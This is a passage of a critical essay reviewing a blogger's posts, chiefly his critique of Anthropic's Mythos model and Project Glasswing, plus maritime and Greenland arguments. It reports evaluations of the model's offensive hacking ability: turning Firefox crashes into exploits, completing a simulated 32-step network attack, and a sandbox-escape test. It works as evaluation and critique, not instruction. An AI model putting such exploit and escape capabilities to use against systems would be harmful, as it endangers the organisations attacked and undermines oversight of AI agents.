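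Ottenheimer's use of maritime history is better supported. On the night of April 14, 1912, the SS *Californian* lay stopped in ice within sight of the *Titanic*'s distress rockets. Its only radio operator, Cyril Evans, had gone to bed shortly before the *Titanic* began calling for help, so nobody aboard heard the calls. An international conference responded in 1914 with a treaty that required ships to keep a continuous radio watch. Ottenheimer recounts that war stopped the treaty from taking effect, but the rule survived in every later version. He also acknowledges that historians dispute the distance between the two ships, which the 1912 inquiry put at eight to ten miles and a 1992 review put at seventeen to twenty.

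He compared the *Californian* with *Launchpad*, the Zuckerberg yacht that had not answered the radio request in Alaska. The comparison is apt, since a large part of what went wrong in 1912 was that nobody on a nearby ship was listening to the radio. His case is even stronger because Evans had nobody to relieve him, whereas the yacht had a crew of about fifty.

The other differences favour the yacht. The Coast Guard had decided within half an hour that the small boat was not in distress, and a cruise ship soon towed it to shelter. The yacht's spokesperson said that help was already under way by the time the crew reviewed the Coast Guard's message. The crew therefore seem to have received the message, though late, and Ottenheimer's headline, "Zuckerberg Yacht Says It Doesn't Listen", is an exaggeration. The radio was also not the only failure in 1912, because the *Californian*'s officers saw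 the rockets and took no effective action.

His reading of the law is less convincing. Under a 1910 treaty, a ship's captain must help anyone in danger at sea, but the owner is not liable if the captain fails to. Ottenheimer says that the drafters exempted owners so that nobody ashore could overrule the captain. He cites no evidence for that motive, and freeing owners from liability wouldn't stop them from giving orders. The clause seems more likely to have been meant to protect shipowners from lawsuits. If so, the treaty is an awkward source for his view that the owner should answer for what the crew did.

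### Pictures, jokes and insults

Sometimes Ottenheimer makes an analogy without arguing for it. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) is sober by his standards, with key findings, recommendations and a table of figures. It opens with a picture of a 450-foot airship and ends with one of its wreck. According to the captions, a promoter named Morrell allegedly sold 250,000 shares in a machine that would carry passengers from coast to coast. After San Francisco banned it, he launched it in Berkeley, California, on May 23, 1908, and it rose about 300 feet, ripped apart and crashed.

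Just above the picture of Morrell's wrecked airship, Ottenheimer advises readers to treat Anthropic's "unproven capability as unproven". That is reasonable, but the picture suggests that the capability doesn't exist. In both cases someone sought investors' money before proving a claim, since Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, but selling shares didn't cause the airship to break apart. Morrell's crash was also poor evidence about airships in general, because Count Zeppelin's were already flying in Germany.

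His jokes often work in the same way. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos* he compares a disappointing demonstration to the end of *The Wizard of Oz*, and Mythos itself to the *Imperator*, a grand warship in the animated film *The Sea Beast* that sinks when it meets a monster. The comparison is funny, but a fictional ship's sinking isn't evidence about Mythos. When a commenter asked why he was cherry-picking and pointed to favourable test results from Britain's AI Security Institute, Ottenheimer answered "who doesn't like cherry pie?" and went back to the film. He could have started with the much better reply that followed, in which he quoted the institute's caveat about well-defended systems and agreed that Mythos had improved on earlier models.

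The insults and digressions also make his argument harder to follow. Ottenheimer calls Nadella's post on X an "eXcrement" and compares the plans of Silicon Valley's rich to "modern slavery dreams on ketamine". In the same short blog post, he moves from coal to a discrimination lawsuit, a novel by Percival Everett and the Magna Carta. Readers who already agree with him may enjoy this, but others have to work out which parts are meant as evidence.

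### Greenland

In a 2026 post on Greenland, Ottenheimer uses colonial history to accuse Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and their associates of seeing the island as a future white nationalist enclave. He also alleges that a Texas company's plan to drill for oil there has "absolutely nothing to do with oil". He quotes no reply from any of those he accuses, and no statement from them describing such an aim.

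Some of Ottenheimer's material is biography that readers can check. Musk grew up in Pretoria under apartheid, and Thiel spent part of his childhood in what is now Namibia, which South Africa then ruled. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led the Canadian branch of Technocracy Inc., a movement that wanted experts to run a North American superstate that included Greenland. Ken Howery, who founded an investment firm with Thiel, is now the American ambassador to Denmark. Ottenheimer cites a Reuters report that Howery took seriously the idea of building a "freedom city", a new city with few regulations, in Greenland.

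Ottenheimer infers the racial motive, largely from family and place. He writes that Musk carries the superstate idea "by blood and by conduct", but Haldeman died when Musk was two. He describes a Nazi flag flying over Thiel's boyhood town in 1989, twelve years after the family had left by his own dating. He also gives no link between the drilling company and either man. By his account, the company has $60 million for a single well in an area where Cairn Energy spent more than a billion dollars and found nothing commercial. That would fit an ordinary speculative oil venture just as well.

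A table in the post makes the inference look firmer than it is. It lists people's names and positions, which readers can verify, but its third column, "Technocracy Aim", mixes reported facts and quotations with motives Ottenheimer supplied himself. His SignalTrace table is much more useful because it lists dated laws, products and events.

The colonial comparison also leaves out the people who live in Greenland. Germany could take and hold Namibia because it had an army there and gave the inhabitants no say. Ottenheimer writes that Greenland's attraction is "the absence of voters", but its 57,000 people elect their own parliament. He does offer evidence of pressure on them, quoting the investor Joe Lonsdale's call for "expanding our country to Greenland" and describing Howery as leading talks on acquiring the island. That is enough to support a charge of expansionism, which he could have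 made without the charge about race.

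## Testing a company's claims: the 2026 Mythos posts

When Anthropic launched Mythos, it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before any public release. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The day after the launch, Carvão (2026) called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*. In his April 13 post, Ottenheimer mainly audited the Mythos system card, the document in which an AI company reports a model's tests, abilities and risks.

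### Seven pages out of 244

Ottenheimer complained on flyingpenguin that only seven of the card's 244 pages are about hacking ability. In those pages he found no list of flaws, severity scores or rate of false alarms, all of which a security team would normally publish. He also found no comparison with fuzzers, programs that hunt for bugs by feeding software huge amounts of varied input. That last omission matters most, because without the comparison nobody can tell how many of the flaws a much cheaper tool would have caught.

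Ottenheimer counted one use of the word "thousands" in the card, and it did not refer to vulnerabilities. He concluded that Anthropic's researchers would not endorse the number in the headlines. But Anthropic explained in the card that it was reporting its real-world findings in a separate blog post, so the number's absence is weak evidence of a split between researchers and marketers. His broader complaint, that Anthropic mostly supported its documents' claims by citing its other documents, was fair.

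He got some smaller things wrong. He wrote that Anthropic "pooped out" at 35 of the 40 hacking puzzles in a benchmark called Cybench, but Anthropic ran only 35 of them, and Mythos solved every one on all ten tries. He also objected that Mythos had an unfair advantage because older models had thirty tries each, but having fewer tries makes an average less certain without pushing it up.

### The Firefox test

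The most widely repeated figure was 181, the number of trials in which Mythos turned a crash in Firefox 147 into a working exploit that could copy a secret. Anthropic gave Mythos fifty groups of crashes that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered, and ran five trials for each group. Mythos succeeded in 72.4% of the 250 trials and gained partial control in another 29.

Ottenheimer was right about the test conditions. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, without the browser's sandbox and other defences. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, in Firefox 148, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser.

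He then pointed to a second chart. Anthropic had noticed that nearly every success used the same two flaws, so it took those out and ran the test again. Full success fell to 4.4%, which is eleven runs if there were again 250. Ottenheimer concluded that Mythos was "NOT distinguishable" from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and cheaper model. Two web pages that transcribe the charts, *Firefox 147* and *Section 3*, give the figures needed to check this:

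| Model | Full success, all flaws | Full or partial success, all flaws | Full or partial success, two flaws removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Mythos succeeded 181 times, but almost always by exploiting the same two of the fifty bugs it could have tried. The fall to 4.4% shows this, and anyone who read the 181 as a count of separate exploits was badly misled. The successes still show that Mythos was reliable with those two bugs. The older models could have used the same two, but Opus succeeded only twice and Sonnet hardly ever.

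Even without the two easy flaws, Mythos achieved at least partial control about seven times as often as Sonnet. Ottenheimer could reply that partial control, which here means a controlled crash, is not a break-in. But he was comparing the models, and they were far apart. (Sonnet's total in the first test, partial successes included, also happens to be 4.4%, which may be where the confusion came from.)

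He also wrote that Anthropic had admitted Sonnet could pick out the best flaws as well as Mythos could. Anthropic had offered this as a hypothesis after "inspecting a few transcripts", words that come just before the passage he quoted. *Cartel or Not?* also said that Anthropic had put the lower number in a footnote. When a reader couldn't find the footnote, Ottenheimer told him to "Try harder." The number is in a chart, not a footnote, below a paragraph explaining why Anthropic ran the second test.

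### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Ottenheimer's other main evidence came from AISLE, an AI security startup, which tested small open-weight models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. By his account, all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One, GPT-OSS-20b, cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), compared with $25 for input to Mythos.

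Ottenheimer wrote that AISLE took the flaws from Anthropic's announcement and pointed the models at them. The models were therefore judging code that somebody had already picked out, and did not have to search a whole operating system for it. In the same post, he dismissed Mythos's score of 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws on which Opus 4.6 had scored 67%. He called it an "open-book exam" because the model receives a description of each flaw, but AISLE's test was an open-book exam too. He also criticised Anthropic for giving no false-alarm rate but reported none for AISLE's models.

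In April, Ottenheimer accepted that the CyberGym improvement was real. But in June he wrote in *The National Academies Launders Mythos* that the score "has been repeatedly proven false", citing AISLE's test and a Cisco study, neither of which had measured the CyberGym score.

Later experiments gave Ottenheimer stronger support. Niels Provos, the engineer who in 1998 introduced the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic featured at launch, reproduced the discovery with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. He also reported new flaws, which are much stronger evidence because nobody could have told the models where to look. In June, a researcher using the name clearbluejar recovered the FreeBSD flaw with two open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card, and gave most of the credit to the software that directed the models.

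Ottenheimer also objected that Mythos's training data included a repair for the flaw it found in FreeBSD. MIT had repaired its own copy of the same code in 2007, and FreeBSD imported an unrepaired copy the next year. In flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, he called the discovery "just retrieval". It is plausible that the training data included the repair, since it was public, but that doesn't prove that Mythos relied on it. Even if it did, the find was useful, because FreeBSD had gone without the fix for 17 years.

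### Carlini's messages and the 75-cent test

In April Ottenheimer accused Anthropic of crediting Mythos with a flaw that an older model had found, apparently the FreeBSD one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, later wrote to him about the series and said he had found the flaw with Mythos. Ottenheimer went on to list this message among his sources for "independent reproduction and refutation", although it refuted his own accusation.

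Ottenheimer reported in flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* that Carlini also separated discovery from exploit development. Anthropic's older models were already good at discovery, and Carlini and his colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious flaws by February. Anthropic presented exploit development as the new ability. It wrote in its launch post that Opus's success rate at developing exploits by itself was near zero, and that employees without security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

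This changes what AISLE's result can prove, because if Anthropic's own older model could find such flaws, it is not very surprising that other models could too. Ottenheimer answered that the company Calif.io had built a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw with Opus 4.6 in four hours. This is good evidence against the idea that only Mythos can help with exploits, but it contradicts the near-zero figure only if Opus worked on its own, which he did not establish. His better argument was that Anthropic had published no exploit that outsiders could replay, so buyers could not check what the higher price was for.

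He then ran his own test with Lyrik, a free tool that he built on Wirken, his system for governing AI agents. Lyrik ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models on code from the launch post and produced eight findings in two minutes for 74.5 cents. Two of the findings matched flaws that Mythos had found. He said that he had not verified the other six and that Lyrik did not attempt exploits.

In his June summary on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer calls Lyrik "an open-source harness" without mentioning that he wrote it. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a version for company boards, also cites the harness. Ottenheimer should have told the boards that he wrote it, since he objects so strongly to companies grading their own products.

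### Attacks on simulated networks

The strongest evidence for Mythos came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, as the reader who accused Ottenheimer of cherry-picking pointed out.

Ottenheimer replied that Mythos had completed the attack only 30% of the time, on a network that nobody was defending, and had failed on another that simulated industrial equipment. Those limits are real, and the institute also didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, which would matter a great deal in a real break-in. But 30% is not a low success rate for an attacker who can try many companies. The rate also rose quickly, with a newer version completing the attack 60% of the time, according to a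 May post on X by Lisan al Gaib (2026).

He used a similar result in the system card to reassure security chiefs. Mythos had found no new way out of one properly configured and fully patched sandbox, and he told them, "You are the environment the model failed against". That was surely untrue of some of them, since Anthropic had written that the weaknesses in its simulated networks, such as outdated software and reused passwords, were "frequently found in real-world deployments". Ottenheimer quoted the list of weaknesses but left out that description.

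Two months later, Ottenheimer wrote on flyingpenguin that an amateur in Addis Ababa had used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least fourteen companies. He presented this as proof that attackers don't need Mythos, which it is, but it also contradicts his April claim that AI gives attackers only a "marginal" speed-up. His advice to security chiefs to patch quickly and keep track of equipment is still sound, since both help against any attacker.

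### Firefox and curl in practice

On April 13, Ottenheimer wrote that no Glasswing partner had yet confirmed a specific finding. Eight days later, Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 flaws in Firefox. Ottenheimer replied that Mozilla's security advisory listed only three entries found with Anthropic's help, and he asked how Mozilla got from three to 271.

Mozilla doesn't give every bug its own entry, which explains most of the discrepancy. By one reader's count, three other entries in the advisory were bundles that together held 316 bugs. Three credited entries are therefore compatible with 271 bugs, though neither number shows how many bugs an attacker could have used.

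Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that AI bug reports had mostly been "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier, but that the bugs were now "very good". It credits other AI models as well as Mythos for the improvement. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that making flaws easier to find helps defenders, because an attacker can no longer spend months finding one and expect it to stay secret. Ottenheimer had made much the same argument on April 13, as a reason not to be frightened.

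The results for curl, a widely used data transfer program, were closer to what Ottenheimer expected. Its developers received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one. Curl's lead developer called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). One in five is a poor rate, but curl's developers were already using AI reviews, and five findings are too few to judge a model by.

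### The June table

In late May Anthropic published its first results from Glasswing. Ottenheimer set them out in his June summary:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Flaws that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical flaws that people checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real (90.6%) | about 1,587 |
| Fixes shown | 75 |

He rightly warned readers not to apply the 90.6% to all 23,019 reports. People had checked only about 8% of them, all from the group Mythos rated most serious, and the less serious findings might be much less reliable.

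But he also wrote that the 90.6% was "from humans" and so was little evidence about the machine. People checked the reports, but Mythos produced them, and about nine in ten of those checked were correct. Anthropic had reviewed only 198 reports by hand at launch, so by the time of the 90.6% figure it had also done much more of the checking he was asking for.

His comparison of 75 fixes with 23,019 reports makes the program look worse than it was. Before a fix can appear, someone has to confirm the flaw, tell the maintainers and wait for them to repair it. The update came about seven weeks after the launch, and Anthropic was following a convention that gives maintainers 90 days. The 75 fixes equal just under 5% of the 1,587 confirmed flaws. That is still low, but it mostly supports Ottenheimer's argument in April that the industry's real shortage is in repairing flaws, not finding them. In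 June he added a sharper criticism, that Anthropic's paid product had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks while volunteers on open-source projects apparently received reports and had to write the fixes themselves.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

Ottenheimer thought Glasswing mattered more than the model. Anthropic, a private company, had decided by itself that a capability was too dangerous for the public, then chosen who could have it. No law gave it that role, and nobody outside the company could appeal its decisions. He expected companies with "worse judgment than Anthropic" to copy the arrangement.

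Ottenheimer called Glasswing a cartel. When a commenter suggested that "private gatekeeping" would be more accurate, he answered with a post on American competition law, which competitors can break by exchanging sensitive information, even through an intermediary. He argued that Glasswing's members compete with one another and might learn about flaws in each other's products before anyone else. In his account, Anthropic was the intermediary, and its credits gave the members a reason to praise the model.

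That might be grounds for an investigation, but he showed no agreement among the members to fix prices or limit supply, and no case of one member exploiting flaws in another's code. By his own account, the members received access to run Mythos on their own code. His argument also conflicts with the rest of the series. The members have a large advantage only if Mythos is unusually good, and if an 11-cent model can do the same work, companies outside Glasswing are missing very little.

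Ottenheimer's question about accountability doesn't depend on how good Mythos is. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, called Glasswing "really necessary". A reader could agree with Stamos and still want someone other than the seller to make the decision.

On June 12, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Ottenheimer had described Glasswing as "regulatory capture", in which a company bends the regulator to its own interests. Forcing a company to withdraw its best products does not look like the act of a captured regulator. But he had also warned that the alarm over Mythos would bring in government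 controls, and that warning is now hard to dispute.

### From the July deadline to the November outages

In June, Ottenheimer said in advance what would count against his claim. Anthropic had promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days, by July 6. He wrote that the report would substantiate the company's claim if it contained a verified list of flaws and the steps to reproduce them, but would confirm his own if it only repeated numbers that the model had graded. Elsewhere he wrote that Anthropic "owes" such a list, which went beyond the promise as he had described it in April. A reader later asked under the June summary whether the company had met the deadline. Ottenheimer did not answer there, and the outcome of his test remains unclear.

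In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class. It cost $10 per million input tokens, 60% less than Mythos, according to press reports that Low (2026) reposted. The release fits Anthropic's account as well as Ottenheimer's. Models of this class had been treated as too dangerous to sell for only two months, and a share offering was on the way, but Anthropic had called general release its "eventual goal" and had presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders.

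Ottenheimer was still writing about the subject in November, when he published "Seven Months After The Boy That Cried Mythos" and then a longer essay on a series of computer outages. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. In *AI Slop as a Service*, Ottenheimer wrote that the harm there came "from the response rather than the threat".

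This is the best support later events have given him. In April he had warned that finding flaws faster than people can repair them would cause trouble, and that alarm does its own damage. But he had also said that thousands of new vulnerabilities sounded "like a Tuesday". By November, bank executives and the agency were reportedly telling Congress that there were more fixes than their systems could absorb.

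In the same essay he said the capability for cheap AI hacking "is here", and attributed the lack of attacks to a lack of incentive. In April he had seen "zero evidence of anything especially dangerous" in Mythos. He can hold both views if he means that Mythos was never special, but universal access to a dangerous capability does not make it safer.

Ottenheimer's one formal forecast was that, through 2026, open-weight models would remain able to reproduce the discoveries that companies marketed as exclusive to their best models. By June, this had already come true for the flaws that Anthropic showcased. That is a fairly easy test, because anyone repeating a published find knows there is something to look for. Cisco's study covered 1.8 billion lines of code but used six frontier models, so it shows only that Mythos had rivals. The new flaws that Provos found are the best evidence that open-weight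 models can make discoveries of their own, though he also used two of Anthropic's models. In April, Stamos had estimated that open-weight models would catch up in about six months, so he and Ottenheimer disagreed mainly about timing. The forecast also leaves out exploit development, which Carlini had told Ottenheimer was the new part.
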